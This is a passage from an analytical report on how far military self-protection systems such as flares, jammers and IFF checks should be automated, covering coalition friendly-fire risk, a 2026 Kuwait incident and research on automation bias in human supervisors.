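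If system delays total 15 seconds, even an automatic response would be too late. A faster countermeasure that needs 5 seconds would leave 5 seconds to decide, about half what a pilot needs for a considered decision. Lack of time is therefore a strong argument for full automation, provided that the equipment is fast enough.

The requirement to identify *all* the conditions is hard to interpret. If it means checking everything about the threat before responding, the system must collect the most evidence in an ambush, when it has the least time, and each extra check lengthens detection and classification. The row makes more sense if "all" means that every threat on the list gets an automatic response, because an ambushed crew cannot respond to any of them by hand.

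An aircraft trying to stay hidden has much more to lose from a false alarm, because automatic jamming would reveal it to every receiver in the area. If a needless transmission does 300 units of harm, an unanswered attack does 1,000, and jamming defeats 80% of real attacks, then jamming automatically is better than staying silent only if more than about 27% of alarms are real. A sensible rule set might automate the response to a detected launch, when the enemy has evidently found the aircraft, and let the pilot decide how to respond to radar locks.

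In all three situations, the paper's recommendation is about right for the time available. It accounts less reliably for the consequences of an error, because these depend on the countermeasure as well as on where the aircraft is.

### Predictable rules

Cook and colleagues do not intend the scheme as another fixed list. They argue more broadly that fixed rules become obsolete as weapons change and predictable as the enemy learns them. Either problem can occur without the other. A new seeker can defeat a flare program that the enemy knows nothing about, and an enemy who knows exactly what triggers a rule can defeat it with old weapons.

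An enemy can exploit the second weakness through deception. Suppose a rule set always turns the aircraft away from a radar that locks on to it. An enemy who knows this can switch on one radar to the north and keep a missile battery silent to the south. The aircraft detects a real lock, follows its rule correctly and flies towards the missiles. Flashing a laser at a tank to use up its smoke exploits the same weakness, but in the aircraft example the enemy chooses the route as well as when the response happens.

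Putting a person in charge does not always help, because a pilot drilled to turn away from every radar lock is also following a fixed rule. The pilot has an advantage over an automatic system only if they have time to notice something odd, such as a lock from a place where nobody would put a battery, and permission to respond differently.

Designers can make some responses less predictable without giving the crew more to do. Imagine two flare programs that each defeat 80% of ordinary seekers. An enemy who captures a dispenser reprograms its missiles to resist the first program, which now defeats only 30% of them. If the controller picks between the two programs at random, it defeats on average

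0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 55%

The enemy does not know the pattern in which flares will come out, but the crew still knows when they will, which is what matters for the safety of people nearby. This works only if the second program is nearly as good as the first, and it does not help against an enemy who just wants the aircraft to waste flares. To counter that, somebody has to change which threat conditions cause a release.

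### Who changes the rules, and when

The paper recommends involving crews in setting flexible rules. It argues that people who help decide what the system does will understand it better, though they will have to work harder. The gain in understanding is plausible, since a Chinook pilot who had helped program the dispenser would not expect SEMI to wait for approval. But how much the extra work matters depends on when the crew has to do it. An hour in a planning room is a small burden, but a minute of menu selection under fire could lose the aircraft.

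A British project of the same period moved much of the work to the planning stage. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, which Taylor, Brown and Dickson presented in April 2002, describes the Ministry of Defence's three-year "Cognitive Cockpit" programme for fast-jet pilots. The programme's test scenario is close to Cook and colleagues' concerns, since the pilot has to use defensive aids and plan a new route when an unexpected threat appears during an already demanding mission.

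The design had three parts. The first monitored the aircraft, the threats and the mission, and recommended actions. The second estimated how well the pilot was coping, using measures such as heart rate, brain activity, gaze direction and use of the controls. The third compared both assessments with the mission plan and managed which tasks the automation took over, within plans the pilot had agreed to.

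Taylor and colleagues found it essential for pilots to keep authority over critical functions while delegating tasks. They wanted a small, easily understood set of levels "short of full automation". They report that overriding a pilot's authority "proved hard to sell", even when the pilot had lost consciousness. The project demonstrated that decision support for defensive aids and re-routing was feasible, but not that aircraft with such support survive more often.

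If a system monitors the pilot and takes over flares when it judges the pilot overloaded, the pilot has to notice the change in automation level while overloaded. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman distinguish this "adaptive" automation, which changes its own role, from "adaptable" automation, whose role the operator changes. They favour the second and model it on a sports team's playbook. The operator and the machine share a structured list of tasks, and the operator can call a whole play or specify parts of it in more detail.

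For self-protection, a play might be called "low-level exit". One command would put flares on automatic for missile launches, leave radar locks at notify only and block releases over the landing zone. The squadron would work out the details on the ground, so the pilot would make one choice instead of three. Miller and Parasuraman argue that this kind of delegation can improve performance while keeping the workload manageable, whereas Cook and colleagues expect flexibility to mean more work. Both could be right if the total work increases but less of it falls in the cockpit. The evidence is not enough to settle the question, because Miller and Parasuraman describe a prototype for planning uninhabited aircraft missions, whose users are not under attack.

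An experiment on attack missions offers some support for keeping pilots involved. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared three ways of dividing the work between person and machine: manual control, partial automation and full automation. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking error was higher under manual control than in either automated condition, but participants responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The researchers concluded that pilots should keep final control of weapon release.

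That conclusion does not apply directly to flares. A pilot attacking a target can usually delay weapon release by a few seconds, but a helicopter crew under missile attack cannot delay releasing flares. The conclusion is more relevant at high altitude, where a pilot who has stayed involved may notice the next threat sooner.

### The cost of flexibility

Instructors have to teach, and testers have to check, every setting that a crew can change. If a rule set has 12 threat conditions and a crew may assign any of the four levels to each, there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible combinations. Testers can ignore most of these because many conditions do not affect each other. But some do, for instance when two responses need the same dispenser. Testing every pair of conditions at every pair of levels involves 1,056 cases, each of which may need several trials.

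If the crew chooses among six presets instead, there are only 72 pairings of a preset with a condition. Instructors can teach six presets by name, and a pilot can probably remember them in combat. Presets also limit the chance that a tired crew creates an untried combination. But they become fixed rules that an enemy can learn and new weapons can make obsolete, so someone must keep revising them and retraining the crews.

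This objection is strong against letting each crew write its own rules, but much weaker against letting a squadron revise a few presets between missions. Cook and colleagues' scheme would suit revision by squadrons fairly well, because it already reduces a very large number of possible settings to six, and planners can match each of the six to a recognisable phase of a mission.

The scheme is based on arguments about the speed of threats, the weaknesses of fixed rules and what is known about people working with automation, not on experiments. There is no evidence in it that crews who change levels by situation lose fewer aircraft, or make fewer needless responses, than crews who leave the switch on automatic all day. A simulator trial could compare the two approaches on the same missions, with false alarms, unfamiliar weapons and an opponent who learns. Until someone runs such a trial, the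 three recommendations above are best treated as reasonable starting points.

### Systems that learn to recognise threats

A conventional radar warning receiver can miss or misidentify a radar built or reprogrammed after the receiver's last library update. Machine learning might reduce this problem by recognising a signal's purpose from its general characteristics, even if the signal matches no library entry.

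The American defence company Raytheon has flown a system meant to do this, the Cognitive Algorithm Deployment System (CADS). The War Zone's *AI-Enabled Cognitive Electronic Warfare Capability Plugs Into F-16’s Existing Radar Warning Receiver* (2025) describes CADS as an addition to a receiver that F-16 fighters already carry. It presents the system as an early form of "cognitive electronic warfare", equipment that adapts by itself to radio-frequency threats, including ones missing from its library. According to FlightGlobal, Raytheon tested CADS on an F-16 in December 2024 over a range near Tucson, Arizona.

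The company's own description is narrower. European Security & Defence (2025) reports from a 24 February announcement that CADS runs learned models on a graphics processor at the sensor and helps to sense, identify and prioritise threats. These functions belong to acquiring and analysing information. The announcement does not describe CADS as controlling a jammer or a dispenser. However, if an aircraft's rules allow radar warnings to release chaff automatically, changing what the receiver recognises also changes when the aircraft releases chaff, even if the release rules stay the same.

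Defence Connect's *Raytheon completes flight testing on fourth-generation radar warning receiver* quotes a Raytheon executive as saying that CADS can run other companies' algorithms "with almost no latency". This could be valuable when there are only a second or two to respond, but it saves very little against a missile 40 seconds away, because the pilot's judgement takes up most of the response time. The announcements give no detection or false-alarm rates for familiar or new radars, so the tests show that the equipment works in flight but not how far to trust its warnings.

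Those rates matter because most unfamiliar signals are probably harmless. Suppose aircraft in one region record 1,000 signals that match nothing in the library, and 5 come from new threat radars. A learned recogniser that flags 90% of the threats and 5% of the other signals would produce about 54 alarms, of which 4 or 5 would be real. That is a great improvement on the library, which would identify none of the five threats. But only about 1 alarm in 12 would be real, and with the earlier values for a hurried operator, a response with a false-alarm cost of 100 should be automatic only when the chance of a real threat is above 1 in 8. The recogniser would be good enough to warn the pilot and to release a cheap decoy, but not to start such a response alone.

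### Systems that choose how to jam

Machine learning could also select the countermeasure. intersec (2022) gives two reasons for letting a machine make decisions in electronic warfare: people are too slow, and they face too many inputs and options to analyse. A jammer can vary its frequency, power, timing and waveform, and may have to protect the aircraft's own radar and radio at the same time.

As with flare programs, complexity is a good reason to let software choose the jamming settings, but not to let it decide whether to transmit. A pilot can approve "jam that radar" without understanding the waveform. Only a lack of time rules out approval, and the time available varies with the threat. In Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial to spectrum*, Karen Haigh, who wrote a book on cognitive electronic warfare, warns that unfamiliar emitters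 can be lethal in "sub-minute time frames". That range includes both fifty seconds, which would be long enough to ask a pilot, and five seconds, which would not.

Haigh also thinks people are too ready to rule out AI decisions in the field, and responds with the example of the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating the state of a system. She has a point that military equipment has long relied on calculations no operator checks. But engineers can work out from a Kalman filter's equations how it will behave when its assumptions hold, whereas they have no comparably short description of what a large learned model will do with a signal unlike any in its training data.

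How predictable such a system is depends mostly on when it learns. If engineers train a model on the ground and then freeze it, it always gives the same output for the same input, so they can investigate a mistake by replaying a recorded signal. A model that keeps learning in flight may respond differently from one day to the next, and two aircraft from one squadron may come to treat the same radar differently. This would make the system harder for both the enemy and the crew to study in advance. The enemy could also try to mislead it, for example by transmitting a threatening signal many times without firing until the system ranks it as unimportant.

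Engineers can use learning without accepting all of this. Cohort's *EW countermeasures developed with artificial intelligence in mind* (2018) describes work at its subsidiary MASS to automate how specialists identify a threat, analyse its weaknesses and develop a countermeasure. Doing this on the ground would shorten the wait for a new library or jamming program and still let people test the result before a crew flies with it. It would not help the first aircraft that encounters a new radar.

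Jamming that learns in flight appears to be further from service than recognition is. A caption in the undated Shephard Media article said cognitive airborne jammers were at least ten years away. SwRI's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, a research institute's page advertising a June 2026 course, still describes machine learning on radio signals as research and development, and lists "autonomous engagement" among its applications.

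An air force that adopts learned recognition before then could have the system only alert the crew to unfamiliar signals, and reserve automatic release for threats in a tested library. Crews would know fairly well what their aircraft would do by itself. But the first pilot to meet a new radar at close range would get a warning and no automatic defence, and would have a few seconds to respond by hand.

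## What changes when allies or neutrals are present?

Cook and colleagues recommend less automation when allied or neutral forces are within range. If a response might violate another country's airspace or strike a neutral emitter (a radar or other transmitter that belongs to neither side), they recommend that the system only notify the crew. In a coalition operation under high threat, they recommend that it prepare a response and notify the crew, which amounts to "prepare and ask" if the system then waits. Under medium or low threat, it should only notify them.

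Allies, neutrals and enemies may use the same equipment or frequencies. Russia and Ukraine both operate the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system, and so does Greece, a NATO member. Even if a pilot's receiver correctly identifies an S-300 radar, the pilot still doesn't know who is operating it.

### Why a better sensor may not help

Suppose ten radars of one type are within range, and two of them are the enemy's. If all ten transmit equally often, a detected radar has a 20% chance of being hostile. More generally,

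chance that a detected radar is hostile = *n*₁ *a*₁ / (*n*₁ *a*₁ + *n*₂ *a*₂)

where *n*₁ is the number of enemy radars of that type and *a*₁ the share of the time they transmit, while *n*₂ and *a*₂ are the same quantities for everybody else's. Enemy crews often keep a radar off to hide it. If the two enemy sets transmit a tenth of the time and the other eight transmit constantly, the chance falls to about 2%.

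A sensor that distinguishes missiles from fires more clearly reduces ordinary false alarms and so makes automatic action safer. Similar improvements don't help here, because the receiver already identifies the type of radar correctly. Some receivers can recognise an individual radar by small irregularities in its signal, but only if someone has recorded that radar before. Otherwise the crew needs other evidence of whose radar it is, such as an IFF reply, a message from the ally or the radar's location.

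Location works well for telling hostile signals from friendly ones when each side keeps to its own territory. Scott's helicopter review, in the trade journal JED, points out that wars against insurgents often have no front line to separate threat zones from safe areas. In such a war, a crew cannot rely on a signal's direction to tell whether it is hostile.

### Borders and neutral emitters

A defensive turn can cause an aircraft to violate another country's airspace. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second in a steady 60-degree bank follows a circle with a radius of about 3.7 kilometres, so it needs 7.4 kilometres of room to reverse course. If it is flying parallel to a border 5 kilometres away and turns towards the border, it crosses after about 28 seconds.

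This part of the recommendation seems too cautious. Borders don't move, so software could check a planned turn against a stored map and automatically turn the other way if that turn would cross a border. It could notify the crew only when the other way leads towards the missile, because somebody then has to choose between a greater risk of being hit and a diplomatic incident.

Neutral emitters are harder to deal with because no map lists them all. A neutral country's air-defence radar will normally track foreign aircraft near its border, and an aircraft's warning receiver may report this as a lock. If the aircraft automatically fired an anti-radar missile, which homes on a radar's transmissions, it could kill the radar's crew and bring their country into the war. Automatic jamming would do less damage, though it might disrupt the radar that controllers use to keep airliners apart.

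Notify-only is a sensible level for both these responses, because anything the system prepared would depend on a guess about who owns the emitter. The delay also does little harm while the radar is only tracking, because the crew can usually turn away.

### How allies fail to recognise one another

In military identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator sends an encrypted challenge, and only a transponder with the current key can give a valid reply. If one country doesn't give its keys to an ally, or an aircraft takes off with the previous day's key, an allied aircraft with a working transponder will look the same to the interrogator as one without a transponder.

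A valid reply to an identification query is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. If a region has 90 friendly and 10 enemy aircraft, and 3% of the friendly transponders are off or faulty, about 3 friendly aircraft will fail to reply, along with the 10 enemy ones. Roughly a fifth of the silent aircraft are then friendly. If 18 of the 90 belong to an ally without the current keys, about 20 friendly aircraft will fail to reply, and two-thirds of the silent aircraft are friendly. A rule that treats silent aircraft as hostile could be tolerable in the first case but would be disastrous in the second.

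A friendly aircraft's transponder may also be off or broken. A pilot over enemy territory may switch it off because its replies could reveal the aircraft, then forget to switch it on again on the way home. In 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado whose transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*.

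Allies can do without IFF if a data link shows them each other's positions. When the link drops, the last reported position soon becomes useless, since an aircraft at 250 metres per second moves 15 kilometres in a minute. Flight plans are a slower substitute, and they help only if they reach the people who might shoot. A crew that changes its route to avoid a storm is also no longer where the plan shows it.

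These checks often fail for a common reason, which makes using several of them less safe than it looks. If IFF, the data link and the flight plan each failed independently for 5% of friendly flights, all three would fail together on about 1 flight in 8,000. But an ally that joins a coalition late may lack the IFF keys, the data link and access to the flight plans all at once, and three checks then protect its aircraft little better than one would.

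The same identification failure can be harmless or fatal depending on national rules of engagement. One country may allow its crews to fire at any aircraft in a closed zone that gives no valid reply to an identification query, while another also requires signs of hostile intent. An allied aircraft with the wrong identification key could therefore be shot down by the first country's fighters, but not by the second's.

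Automatic self-protection can create signs of hostile intent. In a hypothetical case, an allied battery locks its radar on an unidentified aircraft to get a better track, and the aircraft automatically jams any radar that locks on to it. The battery's crew now sees an unidentified aircraft jamming its radar, which many rules of engagement could treat as a hostile act. Neither crew has made an unreasonable decision, but the automatic response has made an ambiguous contact look hostile. This risk gives a coalition a reason not to automate jamming against radars that its members use.

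### Responses that can harm a friend

A missile is equally dangerous to a helicopter whoever fired it, so the missile warning system can release flares without identifying the shooter. If the alarm turns out to be a friendly unit's rocket headed elsewhere, the main loss is usually a few flares. Crews therefore have almost no reason to take flares off automatic when allies are nearby, although other responses are more dangerous to friendly forces.

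| Response | Harm if the source is friendly or neutral | Reasonable level with allies nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Flares | Usually little; burning flares can injure people or start fires below | Unchanged |
| Infrared beam into a missile's seeker | Usually little, because the beam is narrow | Unchanged |
| Chaff or smoke | May hide targets from an ally's radar or sights | Unchanged, except when allies are close |
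| Jamming | May blind an ally's radar or interrupt its radio | Prepare and ask, or notify only |
| Interceptor fired at an aircraft | May kill an allied crew | Prepare and ask, or notify only |
| Anti-radar missile | May destroy an allied or neutral battery | Notify only |

An active protection system on a vehicle doesn't fit the table well, because the danger to friendly forces depends on where they stand and not on who fired the grenade, so a safety sector suits it better than a lower level of automation.

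The scheme's distinction between high and lower threat makes good sense for the dangerous responses. Suppose that with prepare and ask, a crew responds in time to 90% of hostile contacts and wrongly responds to 20% of friendly ones. With notify only, it is slower but has no suggestion to go along with, so it responds to 70% and 10%. These rates are invented. As before, let an unanswered attack cost 1,000 and let the response defeat 80% of attacks. If *p* is the chance that a contact is hostile and *F* the cost of responding to a friendly one, prepare and ask is better when

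*p* × 0.8 × 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.7) > (1 − *p*) × *F* × (0.2 − 0.1)

If the response would shoot down an allied aircraft and *F* is also 1,000, prepare and ask is better when more than about 38% of contacts are hostile. The hostile share could be that high in a heavy attack but would be well below it on a quiet patrol. For jamming, with *F* at 100, the threshold is about 6%. For flares, with *F* at 1, it is about 1 in 1,600, so notify only would almost never be right.

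Cook and colleagues' rows do not distinguish these responses. If a coalition applied "notify only" to everything, a helicopter crew would have to release flares by hand on a low-threat day, even though a shoulder-fired missile would be just as fast that day. The coalition's members would gain almost no safety in return.

### Three American fighters over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, an ally shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. It was the third day of the American war against Iran, which had responded with missile and drone attacks on Kuwait and other Gulf states. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Its *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) gives the time as 11:03 p.m. on 1 March in Washington, just after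 7 a.m. on 2 March in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived.

The term "air defenses" can include fighters as well as missile batteries on the ground, and CENTCOM did not specify which it meant. The next day, people familiar with the episode said ground fire was no longer the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. They suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, an American-built fighter.

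The Wall Street Journal then attributed all three losses to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18, citing three people familiar with initial reports, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). The Journal reported that the jet launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). TWZ could not independently confirm the story.

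The physical evidence fits that account fairly well. Video appears to show one F-15E spinning down with its engines on fire and its tail fins missing. TWZ thinks this damage and the survival of all six crew members suggest small missiles fired from behind, though it does not rule out a larger missile from the ground. A former fighter pilot who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine reached much the same conclusion and thought the missiles were probably heat-seeking. Both based their judgments on the outcome and public footage rather than wreckage.

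Later accounts sound more certain but add little evidence. Air Force Times' May article, *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026), states as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot the aircraft down. It covers a tally by the Congressional Research Service, which works from public sources and has no access to classified damage assessments. The 5 October update of the Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) records only that CENTCOM reported three F-15Es destroyed by friendly fire, and gives no cause. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that specialists think images show an F/A-18's missile hitting at least one of the jets, but adds that public information still does not fully explain the misidentification.

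It is therefore well established that an ally fired by mistake. The shooter was probably a Kuwaiti fighter, but this has not been officially confirmed. It is not publicly known whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, whether they had keys that Kuwaiti aircraft could read, whether the Kuwaiti pilot interrogated them, or whether a ground controller had told the pilot that the jets were hostile.

### Did a human decision help?

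People often propose human approval as the safeguard against shooting at friends, and Cook and colleagues' coalition rows depend on it. If the Journal's account is right, the Kuwaiti pilot decided to fire each of the three missiles, so that safeguard failed three times. The pilot was defending a country rather than operating a self-protection system, so the case provides little evidence about flares or jammers. But it is directly relevant to the belief that an ally is safe as long as a person has to decide to fire.

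The three decisions to launch were probably not independent. A pilot who has decided that one aircraft in a group is Iranian will tend to assume the others are too, just as a machine with a wrong rule would repeat its error. Requiring a decision for every shot may therefore add much less protection than it would if each decision were independent.

The former pilot said allied crews normally interrogate the other aircraft, then identify it by eye if it gives no friendly reply. He thought an F-15E was hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft and said a silent transponder alone was no reason to fire. If the Kuwaiti pilot skipped a step, there is a good case that the fault was in the procedure and not in relying on a person. But a procedure protects allies only when crews follow it under attack, and these crews were under unusual strain. About 21 hours earlier, an Iranian drone had killed six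 American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port. According to an Army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. People may become quicker to fire at anything doubtful after a missed threat like that, though no published finding connects the two events.

It is also unclear whether a machine would have done better, because the public doesn't have the IFF evidence. An automatic system could fire at any aircraft in a closed zone but be unable to fire at one that gives a valid IFF reply. If the F-15Es were replying with keys the system could read, it would not have fired at any of the three. If their transponders were off, it would have fired at all three, while a person who looked carefully might have noticed the mistake.

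A designer can have both kinds of protection by letting the pilot decide whether to fire and having the system block the launch if the target gives a valid friendly reply. This would not protect a friend with the wrong key, and an enemy who obtained a key could use it to block a launch. Still, it would stop a pilot who had forgotten to check whether the target was friendly, and it would not reduce the pilot's time to decide when the target does not reply.

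If the first interpretation is right and a ground battery fired, the case would not be evidence for or against human approval, because nobody has said what mode the battery was in. Even if the fighter account is right, one incident is not enough to estimate an error rate. In December 2024 the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg also shot down a friendly jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes the investigation, which found that rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the error. Both cases suggest that a person's approval is only about as reliable as the training and information behind it.

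The F-15E crews may have had no chance to defend themselves. TWZ points out that if the missiles were heat-seeking, the crews might not have known about the attack until the warhead exploded. Even if the F/A-18 used its radar, detecting an allied fighter's radar was normal in that airspace. A rule set that ignores friendly radars is sensible nearly all the time, but it leaves the crew without a warning in the rare case when a friend attacks. A missile warner like those on helicopters might have helped, since it reacts to any launch, whether by friend or enemy.

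### What a common NATO standard can fix

NATO's standard for defensive aids, STANAG 4781, covers how the parts of a suite connect, not how the suite recognises allies. Manufacturers used to connect these parts with proprietary links, which made each upgrade slow and expensive. The standard sets out an open architecture and a common set of messages, so an air force can add a warning sensor or countermeasure from another company, which JED calls "plug and play". The NATO project behind the standard built on earlier British work, and Saab has a helicopter suite certified to it.

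The standard could indirectly make it easier to set different levels of automation for different responses. One part of it, the Smart Stores Communication Interface, lets a dispenser automatically identify the type of cartridge it holds and communicate with advanced decoys in flight. Some of these decoys transmit radio signals, which flares do not. A dispenser that can distinguish between them could release flares automatically but wait for approval before launching a transmitting decoy near allied radars, though someone would still have to write that rule.

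Standard messages make sensors easy to replace, but this also creates a risk. Two missile warners may send the same message, "missile", with very different false-alarm rates. If a squadron swaps the better one for the worse and keeps its rule set, the new sensor will work immediately, but false alarms may trigger some responses too often for them to be worth automating. The people who maintain the rule set therefore have to recheck the thresholds and levels after each replacement.

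STANAG 4781 standardises connections between the parts of one platform's suite, so it cannot establish whose radar has locked on to the aircraft. Two allies could both comply with it and still have different IFF keys, mission data and rules of engagement. Compliance would not have been an obvious remedy in Kuwait either, because Kuwait is not a NATO member and, if the fighter account is right, both air forces were already flying American-built aircraft.

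Sharing keys and flight plans would do more to prevent such errors, but governments have reasons to hold them back. An enemy might steal a current key from any country that holds it, so each extra holder adds risk, and an enemy with the key can pass as a friend. A flight plan sent to every battery in a coalition is also more likely to leak to the people the aircraft will attack. A coalition could reduce the damage from a theft or leak by giving new members keys that expire within hours and plans that cover only their own sector, though an aircraft whose key expires in flight will also look hostile.

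## How well do people supervise an automatic defence?

Keeping a person in the decision protects allies and bystanders only if that person would refuse a wrong response. In many experiments, people let wrong responses through even when the correct information was on their screen.

Complacency means checking an automatic system too little, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias means relying on the system's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It produces commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong cue, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. Loss of situation awareness means no longer knowing what is happening outside, or what the equipment is doing.

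An officer supervising a ship's gun in "act unless stopped" mode is complacent if they haven't looked at the tracks for ten minutes. They show automation bias if they see that a supposed missile is climbing away from an airport but still let the gun fire because the system labelled the track hostile. They have lost situation awareness if they have forgotten that the ship's own helicopter took off five minutes ago. These failures make each other more likely, since someone who stops checking soon loses track of the helicopter too.

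### The work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why supervision is hard. It mainly covers continuous-process industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to mean the rare and difficult cases, plus the job of watching the machine.

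Taking over from a machine requires skills and knowledge that fade without use. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, but after months of watching an automatic process, the same person may control it like a beginner. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge mentions that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. In an emergency, the operator doesn't have that time and needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

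According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that designers give people "an impossible task" when they ask them to check a computer's decisions. Designers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more information into account, so a person cannot confirm at the computer's speed that it has decided correctly.

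She is clearly right about some self-protection responses. A pilot, for example, cannot re-examine the ultraviolet readings behind a missile warning. But her objection is much weaker when the supervisor knows something the sensors do not measure, such as where friendly infantry are standing.

If a helicopter's flares have been on automatic for a year and the missile warner then breaks, the crew has to spot a smoke trail and press the release button, which they may never have done outside training. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, but that later generations would not have those skills. Pilots who have only flown with automatic flares are in the same position as those later generations.

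### Missing what the machine misses

To find out whether automation itself causes the errors, researchers need to compare how people handle the same events with and without it. Skitka describes such a comparison in *Automation*, a report to NASA on her work with Kathleen Mosier and others. Eighty students did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red.

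Half of the students had an automated aid that was meant to announce each event and recommend a response. It failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for 6 others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. A gauge in the red returned to normal after 10 seconds if nobody responded, so the students had about as long to act as the window calculated earlier for a supersonic sea-skimming missile.

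| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. (Skitka's discussion reports 65% accuracy for those with the aid, but their average of 2.44 misses in six events implies 59%.) Students with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

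The students followed the aid's wrong instructions even though they guessed, on average, that it was right only about 81% of the time. It was actually right 94% of the time. Their errors were more closely related to how they saw their job. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. A crew can therefore know that its missile warning system makes mistakes and still not check it.

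The students handled 88.67 events correctly, almost the same as the 88 the aid would have handled correctly by carrying out its own instructions unsupervised. They corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve errors, but they also failed to respond correctly to about five events on which it was right. If the aid had acted unless a student stopped it, some of those five would probably have gone well, because the student would not have had to act for the response to be correct.

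### Routine work and breakdowns

The same pattern appears across many tasks. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It used a rank correlation, which is +1 if more automation always went with better results and −1 if it always went with worse ones. Jamieson and Skraaning are sceptical about what such experiments can predict, but they accept that the meta-analysis used reasonable criteria for choosing studies.

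With more automation, the routine performance of people and machines together was better as long as the automation worked (an average of +0.51). Their performance after it broke down completely was worse (−0.34), and situation awareness declined (−0.29). Operators reported slightly less workload, though two experiments strongly suggested the opposite.

The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also chose an action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. If this is right, the largest loss occurs when a system goes from only reporting a threat to also selecting the response. But the −0.90 is weak evidence, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same laboratory in Berlin.

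In the first experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Some worked by hand. Others had an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended actions, or one that carried out the whole repair after the student confirmed it. Students with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual control. But complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids, including the one that only diagnosed faults.

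The results were somewhat different in earlier research summarised by Manzey and colleagues. Pilots dealing with simulated icing made worse decisions when an aid gave wrong advice than when they had no aid, and the harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as describing the problem. Under either set of findings, setting a threat condition to "notify only" does not guarantee that the operator will judge the threat independently.

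A breakdown also differs from a wrong response, because the crew has to take over the work of a dispenser's computer that fails but has to reject the classification of a working one that labels a friendly helicopter a threat. The correlations for breakdowns cover only computer failure, and the students' 65% in Skitka's experiment comes from a situation closer to a wrong response.

### Approval or veto?

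Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others that used an earlier version of the space-capsule task. One aid recommended repairs for the participants to carry out, and another made the repairs itself unless the participant vetoed them within a fixed time. Participants with the veto spent more time checking the diagnosis, even though the aid would act without their approval, and they coped better when the automation later failed.

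A deadline may make people pay closer attention, or people may check more when they don't have to do the repair themselves. But Manzey and colleagues point out that time pressure differed between the groups and that practice had strong effects, so the result is hard to interpret. The first of the aids also differed from "prepare and ask" because participants had to perform the repair, not just approve it. The experiment gives reason to doubt that a veto always makes people passive, but it is too weak a basis for recommending a veto over approval.

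The result of inattention does clearly differ between the two, so a designer who expects lapses should choose according to whether a missing response or a needless one would be worse.

### From students to trained crews

These were mostly civilian laboratory tasks, and the students had little to lose by making a mistake. Trained crews ought to do better because they know their equipment, rehearse together and may die if they make a mistake. Sometimes they do. Pilots in a NASA simulator, for example, refused orders to descend because they felt too close to the ground.

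Expertise does not remove the bias, though. The participants in the icing experiment were pilots, and the wrong advice misled them even though they could feel motion that contradicted it. Skitka reports that a companion study at NASA, with pilots in two-person crews, also found automation bias. Three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts on realistic simulators, and this made no visible difference to the trade-off.

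Some features of the laboratory tasks make supervision easier than it would be in service. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, whereas a helicopter pilot often has nothing reliable to compare a missile warning with. The students also dealt with 100 events in about 67 minutes. A ship's crew may watch for months without an attack, which is much closer to the conditions in which Bainbridge thought attention would fail.

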